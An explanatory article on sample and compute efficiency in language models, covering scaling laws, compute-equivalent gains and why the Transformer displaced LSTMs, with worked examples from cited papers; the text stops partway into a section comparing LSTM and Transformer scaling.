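# Sample efficiency as the test for a new neural architecture, and why gains like LSTM to Transformer are hard to repeat

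## What is sample efficiency, and how are two architectures compared?

Sample efficiency measures how little training data a machine-learning model needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers also call it data efficiency or, for language models, token efficiency. A model that reaches a certain score after training on one billion words is more sample-efficient than one that needs two billion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). Models are usually compared with people, who learn language from far less text.

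Sample efficiency matters for the design of language models because of the switch, around 2017, from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) to the Transformer. LSTMs, the leading models until then, process text step by step and carry a fixed-size memory forward. In a Transformer, each word can draw directly on other words in the text. The switch greatly reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance, and the reduction appears to grow as models get larger. Anyone who asks whether a new design could repeat that gain has to say what kind of gain they mean, since a design may save training data, training computation or the cost of running the finished model.

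### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A neural network turns input into output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Most of the multiplications involve numbers called parameters, which training adjusts to improve the output. The architecture is the fixed pattern in which the operations follow one another. It is distinct from the network's size (the number of parameters, written N), the training data, and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). The same architecture can have 60 million parameters or 70 billion.

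Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word. D is the number of tokens in training.

At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over the text. Lower is better. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, which researchers call the irreducible loss.

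Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a Transformer performs about 2N operations to process one token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as many again. Training therefore costs about 6N operations per token, and the whole run costs

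C ≈ 6ND.

A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in training compute. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.17 for Olmo 3 7B, a seven-billion-parameter Transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, and 2.02 for the 32-billion-parameter version. Undoing the logarithm gives typical probabilities for the correct token of about 11 and 13 per cent. By the 6ND rule, the larger model used more than four times as much training compute.

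### Data, training compute and running cost

Sample efficiency concerns D, while compute efficiency is how few training operations (C) a model needs to reach a given performance. The compute needed to run the finished model is a third quantity. It is about 2N operations per token, so it depends on the model's size and not on how long the model was trained.

A model that takes more compute to train than another can take much less to run. Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B, released by Meta in 2024, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³. Llama 3 8B took somewhat more compute to train, but it takes about a ninth as much to run. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such models as deliberately overtrained,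 meaning their developers train a small model on more data than the training budget alone would justify, because the resulting model takes little compute to use.

Data and training compute, by contrast, fall by the same percentage if the models use the same compute per token and process each token only once, because total compute is then a fixed amount per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Merrill and colleagues nearly met these conditions when they replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3 7B with a modern recurrent layer and kept the size and training speed close to the original. Their hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens, and therefore 35 per cent fewer operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the reduction was 49 per cent. Both figures come from the same pair of training runs, so a claim about efficiency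 means little without the performance measure.

When two models differ in size, the one that needs fewer tokens doesn't necessarily need less compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that large models reach a given loss with fewer tokens than small ones, but they use more compute to process each token.

It also fails when training repeats the data, because D in the compute formula counts every token processed, including repeats, while the amount of distinct text stays the same. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how low the loss could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. Repetition helped at first, but then the models began to overfit, matching the training text so closely that they did worse on new text. Penalizing large parameter values at up to thirty times the usual strength fixed this, and averaging the predictions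 of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. They extrapolated the combined method's loss to infinitely many, infinitely large models, and estimate that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match it.

The improvement required more compute. One of the tuned models, with 300 million parameters, went through the 200 million tokens sixteen times, which took sixteen times the operations of a single pass. The architecture was an ordinary Transformer throughout. Developers can therefore improve sample efficiency somewhat just by using more compute, so a comparison of two architectures is informative only if both have the same opportunity to benefit from it.

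An architecture can also save compute without reducing the amount of data it needs. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens. A looped Transformer, which sends data through the same block of layers several times, used 2.2 times less compute to match the best loss of a carefully tuned standard Transformer.

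The figure of 6N operations per token is an approximation, and it tends to be less accurate for new architectures. In a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count towards the compute. In a looped Transformer, the repeated parameters count once for every pass. Attention, which relates tokens to one another, adds compute per token that grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, in a standard Transformer with an internal width of 4,096, attention adds about a sixth of the base compute at a length of 8,192 tokens and about 2.7 times the base compute at 131,072. An architecture without attention avoids this addition, so the same saving in tokens can save more compute on long texts than on short ones.

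### Scaling laws

A single pair of training runs compares two architectures at one size only. To compare them over a range, researchers train many models and fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from parameters, data or compute. The standard form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

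L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training data. The scaling exponents α and β set how fast each penalty shrinks as the model and dataset grow. The scaling constants A and B multiply the penalties by amounts that don't change with scale.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original paper's graphs and found that the published values fitted the data poorly. Most of the misfit came from rounding those values, and the rest came from the fitting software stopping too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

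Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the corrected values, the formula gives it a size penalty of 0.050 and a data penalty of 0.132, for a predicted loss of 2.00. Hoffmann and colleagues gave Chinchilla the same compute budget but made it four times smaller and trained it on over four times as much text. Its size and data penalties are 0.081 and 0.075, for a predicted loss of 1.97. Gopher had too many parameters for its data, so shifting compute from model size to training data lowered the predicted loss.

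Compute-optimal training means splitting the budget so that the loss is as low as possible. If C is fixed, then D = C/6N, and the loss depends on N alone. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed proportion along the best path, and both shrink at the same rate as compute grows. With the corrected values, the best split is around 20 tokens per parameter. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), show that this common rate is γ = αβ/(α + β), so the law reduces to a formula in compute alone:

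L(C) = E + A·C^(−γ)

Here A is a new constant that absorbs both earlier ones. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) makes the conversion in the opposite direction, recovering α and β from a fitted compute curve and the rate at which the best amount of data grows.

The two-part formula also gives the extra compute needed to gain sample efficiency through size. With the corrected values, doubling the parameters of any compute-optimal model lets it reach the same loss with about 43 per cent less data but about 15 per cent more compute. Further increases in size save less and less data. Even an infinitely large model would need about a seventh of the original data, because the data penalty remains after the size penalty has vanished.

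### The compute-equivalent gain

The usual single-number measure of an improvement is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute the old method needs to match the new method's performance. If an old architecture needs three times as much compute as a new one to reach the same loss, the gain is 3. Davidson and colleagues introduced the idea in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They looked for published cases in which a smaller, enhanced model outperformed a larger, plain one and compared the training compute of the two.

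Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, turned the single number into a function. Their gain f(C) is defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. Two scaling laws are enough to calculate it. Let the old architecture have constant A and exponent γ, and the new one A′ and γ′. Both share the same E, because the unpredictability of a text does not depend on the model that processes it. If the old architecture uses compute C and the new one uses C′, equal loss means

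A·C^(−γ) = A′·C′^(−γ′).

Solving for C′ and dividing C by the result gives the gain:

f(C) = C/C′ = (A/A′)^(1/γ′) · C^(1 − γ/γ′)

When the exponents are equal, the last factor is C⁰ = 1, so the gain is (A/A′)^(1/γ) at every scale. On a log-log plot of reducible loss (the loss minus E) against compute, the two laws are parallel straight lines.

Such a gain can still be large, because when the exponent is small, a small change in the constant greatly changes the resources needed. If γ is 0.10, lowering A by a tenth reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.9. For data, Merrill and colleagues held the exponents equal and found a constant B about 12 per cent lower for their hybrid than for the Transformer. With their exponent of 0.22 and the other terms unchanged, the Transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid. They describe a k-fold cut in the constant as a k-fold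 saving in resources, which would be true only for an exponent of 1, but their projections of token savings use the full formula.

When the new architecture has the larger exponent, its line is steeper and the gain grows as C^(1 − γ/γ′). If γ = 0.08 for the old architecture and γ′ = 0.10 for the new one, the power is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. Five tenfold increases multiply it by ten. In the table, both kinds of improvement start from a gain of 5.

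| Compute used by the old architecture (FLOPs) | Gain with equal exponents | Gain with exponents 0.08 and 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 5 | 5 |
| 10¹⁹ | 5 | 7.9 |
| 10²⁰ | 5 | 12.6 |
| 10²¹ | 5 | 20 |
| 10²² | 5 | 31.5 |
| 10²³ | 5 | 50 |

An experimenter could not tell the two apart at 10¹⁸ operations without also training at other scales. The exponents need not differ by much for the gain to grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues fitted 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, a difference that would nearly double the gain with each tenfold increase in compute.

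The formula uses the old architecture's compute. If it used the new architecture's compute instead, the power would be γ′/γ − 1, which is 0.25 in the example, and the gain would rise by a factor of about 1.8 for each tenfold increase in compute. Both versions describe the same two laws, but a reader who confuses them will misjudge how fast the advantage grows. Chen and colleagues plot their multipliers against the standard Transformer's compute, as in the formula above. In their experiments, the multiplier for a deeper, narrower Transformer stayed near 1.08, which indicates a better constant. With a small change to how information passes between blocks of layers, the multiplier rose from 1.12 at 10¹⁸ operations to 1.25 at 10²⁰, which indicates a better exponent.

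*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls the two kinds of improvement compute-independent and compute-dependent. A compute-dependent improvement, also known as a scale-dependent gain, is one whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute.

Exponents are hard to measure accurately. Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit implies γ of about 0.154, while Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit, on data recovered from the same experiments, implies about 0.178. If these values belonged to two architectures, the formula would show a gain that grew by a factor of about 1.4 with every tenfold increase in compute, all of it an artefact of curve fitting. Part of the difference comes from the estimate of E, since subtracting a higher floor makes the remaining curve steeper. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues use one value of E for all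 the architectures they compare, as do Chen and colleagues. The text and how it is divided into tokens also affect the exponent, so values from different studies can't be used to rank architectures.

Tuning matters as much. When Chen and colleagues trained one of their modified Transformers with settings chosen for the standard model, its advantage in the exponent disappeared. Poor tuning can also make a new architecture look better than it is, if its designers tune it carefully but train the older architecture with unsuitable settings.

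Whether an efficiency gain is constant or grows with compute matters to forecasters because many of them multiply training compute by the gain to get what Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls effective compute. A constant gain raises that figure once, while a growing gain raises it again with each larger compute budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) adds that a growing gain can look like a steady stream of new inventions when much of the progress comes from using one older invention with more compute.

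## How do LSTMs and Transformers work, and why did one replace the other?

LSTMs and Transformers differ in how information from earlier tokens reaches the current position. In the sentence "The dog chased its tail", "dog" helps predict "tail". An LSTM has to carry information about "dog" forward through "chased" and "its", while a Transformer retrieves it from the position of "dog".

Recurrent networks had to process training text one token at a time, which left much of the hardware idle, and had to fit all the earlier text into a fixed-size memory. The Transformer removed both limits, but the computation its attention requires grows with the square of the text's length.

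### Simple recurrent networks

Both architectures begin by converting each token into a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. A recurrent network also keeps a vector called the hidden state, h, and updates it at every token. If x_t is the vector for token number t, the simplest update is

h_t = tanh(W·h_{t−1} + U·x_t + b)

W and U are matrices (tables of parameters) and b is a list of parameters. All three stay the same at every step. The tanh function squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The network computes its next-token probabilities from h_t.

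For the example sentence, the network computes h₁ from "The", then h₂ from h₁ and "dog", and so on. When it has to predict "tail", it has only h₄, and any information about "dog" in h₂ has gone through two more updates. The size of h is fixed, so if it has 1,000 numbers after five tokens, it still has 1,000 after five thousand.

Training relies on the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. To learn that "dog" matters for "tail", the calculation must work backwards from the loss at the later token through every update in between. Each update multiplies the signal by a matrix J, which depends on W and on the slope of the tanh function. The signal from step t back to step k therefore contains the product

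J_t · J_{t−1} · … · J_{k+1}

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) analysed when this product shrinks or grows. If every factor reduces the signal to 0.9 of its size, 35 per cent remains after 10 steps and 0.003 per cent after 100, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem. If every factor multiplies the signal by 1.1 instead, it becomes nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps, and a single adjustment can wreck the network. Pascanu and colleagues dealt with this growth by clipping the gradient, which means scaling it down whenever its length exceeds a threshold.

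Vanishing gradients have no such simple fix, because the gradient as a whole can keep a normal size. *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* (Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) explains that recent tokens still contribute strongly to the gradient and only the contribution of distant tokens disappears. Simple recurrent networks therefore learn short-range patterns easily but not long-range ones.

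### The LSTM's cell and gates

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tackled the problem in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997). Their network has a second vector, the cell state c, which it changes mainly by addition. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, set out the version that became standard. Without some optional connections from the cell to the gates, it is:

z_t = tanh(W_z·x_t + R_z·h_{t−1} + b_z)

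i_t = σ(W_i·x_t + R_i·h_{t−1} + b_i)

f_t = σ(W_f·x_t + R_f·h_{t−1} + b_f)

o_t = σ(W_o·x_t + R_o·h_{t−1} + b_o)

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ z_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector z_t holds new content the network might store. The input gate i_t sets how much of it enters the cell, the forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell state remains, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state.

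Suppose one entry of the cell is 2.0 after "dog". At "chased", the network computes a forget gate of 0.95, an input gate of 0.1 and new content of 0.5 for that entry. The new value is 0.95 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.95, so the entry barely changes. With an output gate of 0.8, the corresponding entry of the hidden state is 0.8 × tanh(1.95), or about 0.77.

The gradient benefits in the same way, because the direct path from c_t to c_{t−1} multiplies it only by the forget gate. With a gate of 0.99, 37 per cent of the gradient remains after 100 steps. The 1997 design had no forget gate, so the factor was exactly 1, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that the network could learn to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. Later work added the forget gate so that the network could reset its memory.

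The forget gate can make the signal fade again. Jozefowicz and colleagues point out that the usual small random starting values set the gate to about 0.5, which halves the signal at every step and leaves less than a thousandth of it after ten. Starting the gate's bias, b_f, at 1 raises the gate to about 0.73, and starting it at 2 raises it to 0.88. Jozefowicz and colleagues found that many practitioners didn't know about this adjustment, and without it an experimenter could wrongly conclude that LSTMs can't learn long-range patterns.

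### The search for a better recurrent cell

The LSTM's set of gates looked arbitrary, and from 2015 to 2017 several groups used large amounts of computing to search for something better. Jozefowicz and colleagues wrote a program that mutated existing designs by swapping their functions and connections. It evaluated 10,000 architectures, of which 1,000 passed a simple memorization test, and tried about 230,000 combinations of architecture and training settings. The program searched for designs that did well on arithmetic, artificial XML code and the Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words of English.

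The three best discoveries all resembled the existing gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simplified LSTM. They beat the standard LSTM on arithmetic and XML. On English text, the LSTM did clearly better than they did when trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. Its perplexity was 79.8 when the forget bias started at 1, against 89.5 for the best of the three discoveries and 91.7 for the GRU. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better, and a perplexity of 80 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely words. Jozefowicz and colleagues concluded that if much better architectures exist, "they are not trivial to find".

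Greff and colleagues made eight variants of the LSTM, each with a single change. They trained these and the standard LSTM on speech, handwriting and music, using 200 random combinations of settings for each model on each task. The 5,400 runs took nearly 15 years of processor time. No variant was significantly better than the standard LSTM, and removing the forget gate or the final tanh made results worse on all three tasks. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in test performance.

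Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested whether uneven tuning explained the apparent lead of newer cells. They used an automated tuner to choose settings for the LSTM and two newer designs with better reported results. One was the Recurrent Highway Network, and the other was a cell that a computer search had selected from thousands of candidates (NAS). The table gives test perplexities for models with about 24 million parameters.

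| Recurrent design | Penn Treebank, earlier published result | Penn Treebank, after tuning | Wikitext-2, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

After tuning, the LSTM, the oldest design, came first on both collections of text. Its score improved from 78.4 to 58.3, a bigger gain than the lead reported over it for either newer cell. The improvement came from better dropout, shared parameters and other details not specific to the cell. On a third, larger dataset, the designs were nearly level. Melis and colleagues admit that their set-up may have favoured LSTMs somewhat, but think it more likely that the Recurrent Highway Network's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly than earlier researchers had tuned the LSTM.

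Every design in these studies took a fixed-size state and the next token and produced a new fixed-size state. The searches varied the computation inside that step but kept the step itself, along with both of its limits, so the results weren't evidence that architecture in general had stopped mattering. Melis and colleagues released their paper in July 2017, a month after the Transformer paper appeared.

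### Attention as an addition to recurrent translators

Attention came from machine translation. In the first neural translators, one recurrent network, the encoder, compressed the source sentence into a single vector, and a second, the decoder, produced the translation from that vector. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that the vector was a bottleneck, because it was the same size for a five-word sentence and a fifty-word one.

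They kept the encoder's state at every source word, h₁ to h_n, instead of only one summary. Before producing each word of the translation, the decoder scored every one of these states for relevance, converted the scores into weights α that add up to 1, and took the weighted average:

context = α₁·h₁ + α₂·h₂ + … + α_n·h_n

The context vector was therefore different for every output word. A small neural network calculated the scores and was trained with the rest of the system, so nobody had to label which English word corresponded to which French one. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put most weight on "Area" while producing "zone", even though "Area" comes last in the English phrase and "zone" comes first in the French.

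Bahdanau and colleagues trained both versions for about five days on the same English–French data. Attention raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, from 17.82 to 26.75. The version without attention got much worse on long sentences, while the one with attention did not, even at 50 words or more. When trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, the version with attention scored 21.50, still above the 17.82 that the version without it scored after training on sentences of up to 50 words. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported a gain of 5.0 BLEU points from attention in translation between English and German.

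In these systems, attention linked the decoder to the encoder, but both were still recurrent. Google's 2016 translation system, GNMT, used attention to connect an encoder with eight LSTM layers to a decoder with eight more.

### Attention without recurrence

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent networks and used attention within each text as well. In their Transformer, every position computes three vectors from its current content by multiplying it with three learned matrices. The query represents what the position is looking for, the key is what other positions' queries are compared with, and the value is the content that a position passes on. If the queries, keys and values of all positions form the rows of the matrices Q, K and V, and d is the length of each key, then

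Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of positions, which is the dot product of one position's query and the other's key (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries). The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so that each row becomes a set of positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying these weights by V gives each position a weighted average of the values.

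At the fourth position of "The dog chased its tail", the model must predict the word after "its". This example uses invented numbers. Each key has four entries, so √d = 2, each value has two entries, and the query at "its" is (2, 1, 0, 1). In a trained model, the vectors are longer and their entries rarely have a simple meaning.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
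| The | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | (0, 1) |
| dog | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.76 | (4, 0) |
| chased | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.10 | (1, 3) |
| its | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.10 | (0, 2) |

The exponentials of 0, 3, 1 and 1 are 1, 20.1, 2.7 and 2.7, which add up to 26.5, so "dog" gets a weight of 20.1/26.5, or 0.76. The weighted average of the values is about (3.13, 0.55), most of which comes from "dog". "Tail" is missing from the table because a language model may not use the token it has to predict. The Transformer enforces this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

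Without the division by √d, "dog" would have received a weight of 0.96. Dot products tend to be larger for vectors with more entries, with a typical size of √d if the entries are independent with variance 1. Very large scores would give nearly all the weight to one token, and the gradient would then be too small for training to correct a wrong choice.

A Transformer layer carries out several attention calculations side by side, called heads, each with its own smaller queries, keys and values. One head may link a pronoun to its noun while another links a verb to its object. The layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by another matrix. It then applies a small two-step network to each position separately:

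FFN(x) = max(0, x·W₁ + b₁)·W₂ + b₂

The layer adds the input of each of these two parts to its output, then rescales the sum (layer normalization). The addition keeps the gradient from vanishing across layers, much as the LSTM's cell does across tokens. The smaller of Vaswani and colleagues' two models had six such layers in its encoder and six in its decoder. It used vectors of 512 numbers, eight heads, and 2,048 numbers in the middle of the two-step network. Most later language models keep only a stack of decoder-style layers.

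Attention by itself doesn't account for word order, since shuffling the earlier rows of the table would not change the weighted average. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added sine and cosine values to each token's vector, calculated from the token's position.

### The translation results of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on 4.5 million English–German and 36 million English–French sentence pairs, using one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). The smaller "base" model took 12 hours to train and the "big" model took three and a half days. The table compares the models' scores and estimated training compute with those of GNMT and ConvS2S. ConvS2S was a translation model that used convolution, which combines neighbouring words. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models.

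| Model | English–German BLEU | Training FLOPs | English–French BLEU | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, single model | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT, ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

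On English–German, the base model beat the GNMT ensemble with about 1/55 of the compute. The big model used as much compute as a single GNMT model and scored 3.8 points higher. The English–French results were less one-sided. The base model scored below GNMT, and the big model's score is 41.8 in the paper's abstract and results table but 41.0 in its text. The lower figure would put it slightly below both ensembles. The big model still used only about a sixth of the compute of a single GNMT model.

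Vaswani and colleagues estimated these compute figures by multiplying the length of each training run by the number of GPUs and the speed each type of GPU can sustain. The figures therefore overstate the arithmetic done by a network that leaves its GPUs partly idle.

The comparison also mixed the effect of the architecture with that of everything else that had changed since GNMT. To separate these effects, *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) gave an LSTM translator the Transformer's training techniques, layer normalization and multiple attention heads. The resulting model, RNMT+, scored 28.49 on English–German, against 27.94 for the big Transformer in the same set-up and 24.67 for GNMT. On English–French, RNMT+ scored 41.00 and the Transformer 40.73. So removing recurrence did not cause the large gap in quality between GNMT and the Transformer.

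RNMT+ and the big Transformer also needed about the same amount of training data. On English–French, RNMT+ finished training after 8.5 passes through the dataset and the Transformer after 8.3. On English–German, they took 24.6 and 26.9 passes. At roughly 375 million parameters each, the Transformer was no more sample-efficient than a well-tuned LSTM translator. But RNMT+ had attention over the source sentence, so the experiment doesn't compare the Transformer with a purely recurrent network. It also covered only single sentences, where a fixed-size memory matters least.

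Researchers switched to the Transformer anyway. According to the 2019 review *Context in Neural Machine Translation*, nearly every system in the 2018 news task of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, used it.

### Training one step at a time

RNMT+, an LSTM model, matched the Transformer's quality but needed much more GPU time. On English–French, both took 120 hours to train, but RNMT+ used 32 GPUs and the Transformer used 16. RNMT+ performed about 10 per cent fewer operations per sentence pair, but each GPU processed only 30 pairs per second, compared with 50 for the Transformer. Each GPU therefore did little more than half as much arithmetic per second with RNMT+ as with the Transformer.

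A recurrent layer can't compute the hidden state h₄ before it has h₃, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps, one after another. In a Transformer layer, the queries, keys and values at every position depend only on the layer below. The whole text is already known during training, so the layer can process all the positions at once with a few large matrix multiplications, the kind of work GPUs do fastest. A recurrent network can process several texts in parallel to use more of the GPU, but Vaswani and colleagues note that memory limits this when the texts are long. Parallel processing within a text helps a Transformer during training and when it reads a prompt, but when it writes, it also produces one token at a time.

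The same hardware could complete more operations in a day with a Transformer than with an LSTM. A count of arithmetic operations, such as C ≈ 6ND, leaves out this advantage, so the Transformer's practical gain was larger than a comparison in FLOPs alone would show. Developers could use the extra operations to train larger models on more text.

LSTM-like networks can be trained in parallel with a different training method. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) does this by treating the hidden states of a whole text as the unknowns in one system of equations. The method guesses all the states, replaces the nonlinear update with a linear approximation around that guess, solves the linear system and repeats. Linear updates can be combined in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, so each solution for a text of 1,024 tokens takes about 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. Three repetitions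 were enough in all the experiments, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than step-by-step calculation.

With it, they trained models of about seven billion parameters. The LSTM version reached a perplexity of 9.16, against 9.55 for a Transformer and 8.62 for Mamba2, a linear RNN. Their LSTM differed from the 1997 version because they removed the connections between different entries of the hidden state, to keep the calculation manageable, and added components from Mamba that their Transformer lacked. The result shows that step-by-step training no longer prevents nonlinear recurrent networks from reaching this size, but it doesn't show how the classic LSTM would have done.

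Step-by-step updating, which the Transformer gave up, also helps a model keep track of a changing state. In Danieli and colleagues' tests of single layers, the LSTM version always correctly determined whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, which only requires flipping a stored bit each time it reads a one. An attention layer was right 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) cites a more general result, that Transformers and some linear RNNs can't solve every problem that requires tracking a changing state.

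### A memory of fixed size

The LSTM's other limit, its fixed-size memory, would have remained even with faster training. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a counting argument. Suppose a network reads a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D and must then repeat it. There are D^L possible strings. If the network's memory can take only S different states and S is smaller than D^L, some strings must leave it in the same state, and it will then produce the same output for all of them. It can therefore repeat at most S strings correctly, so the probability of an error is at least 1 − S/D^L, however the network updates its memory and however many parameters it has.

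A memory of 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the memory could hold at most about 2,000 random tokens. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for recent fixed-memory designs, including extended versions of the LSTM. A Transformer keeps the keys and values of every token it has read, so its memory grows with the text.

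Real networks fall well short of this limit. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, the best of the fixed-memory models. The LSTM didn't learn the task, although it managed shorter strings. It had only 40 million parameters, compared with 160 million for the others, because larger LSTMs were too hard to train. On ordinary text, *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) reports that a standard LSTM language model made effective use of about 200 tokens of context, regardless of the model's size, and was much less sensitive to word order in the more distant part of that context.

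In the copying experiment, the architecture alone changed sample efficiency by a factor of about 100, but this result is weak evidence about average text. Among the pretrained models that Jelassi and colleagues tested, the Mamba models predicted ordinary text better than Pythia, a family of Transformers, but were far worse at finding a number in a phone book included in their input. Predicting most tokens in ordinary text doesn't require exact recall of something far back, so weak recall may barely affect the loss.

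### The cost of attention

A memory that keeps every token also takes more work to search as the text grows. For a text of n tokens and vectors of d numbers, Vaswani and colleagues estimate that an attention layer takes around n²·d operations and a recurrent layer around n·d², a ratio of n/d. With 512 numbers per vector and a sentence of 50 tokens, attention takes about a tenth as many operations as recurrence, so it saved computation for the translation systems of 2017. With 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, it takes 32 times as many. Doubling the length of a text doubles the operations for recurrence and quadruples them for attention.

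A Transformer's storage also grows in proportion to length. At that width and length, a standard Transformer stores about 1.1 billion numbers per layer for its keys and values, while an LSTM layer of the same width stores 8,192 regardless of length.

*Anchor* (2026) traces the problem to the exponential in the softmax. The exponential of a dot product can't be split into a finite list of numbers that depend only on the key and another list that depends only on the query. A model therefore can't add up the earlier tokens in advance and must keep them all until it knows the query. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves that any method that calculates this kind of attention accurately for all inputs needs computation that grows with the square of the sequence length, assuming a common conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems. The proof covers the worst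 case, so typical text could be easier. If a polynomial replaces the exponential, the computation grows only in proportion to the length. The earlier tokens then fit into a fixed-size summary, which makes the layer a linear RNN and brings back the limit on what it can recall.

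## How large was the Transformer's advantage, and did it grow with scale?

In small experiments on web text, a plain LSTM needed about 6 to 30 times as much training compute as a Transformer to reach the same loss, and the factor grew with the compute budget. Experiments on speech showed a similar trend. The gains of several hundredfold or more cited in discussions of AI progress come from extrapolating the trend far beyond the largest LSTMs in these experiments.

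### Early and late tokens

In their 2020 study of scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. They compared models with equal numbers of parameters, not counting those that convert tokens into vectors. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the Transformers did, but they predicted later tokens less well.

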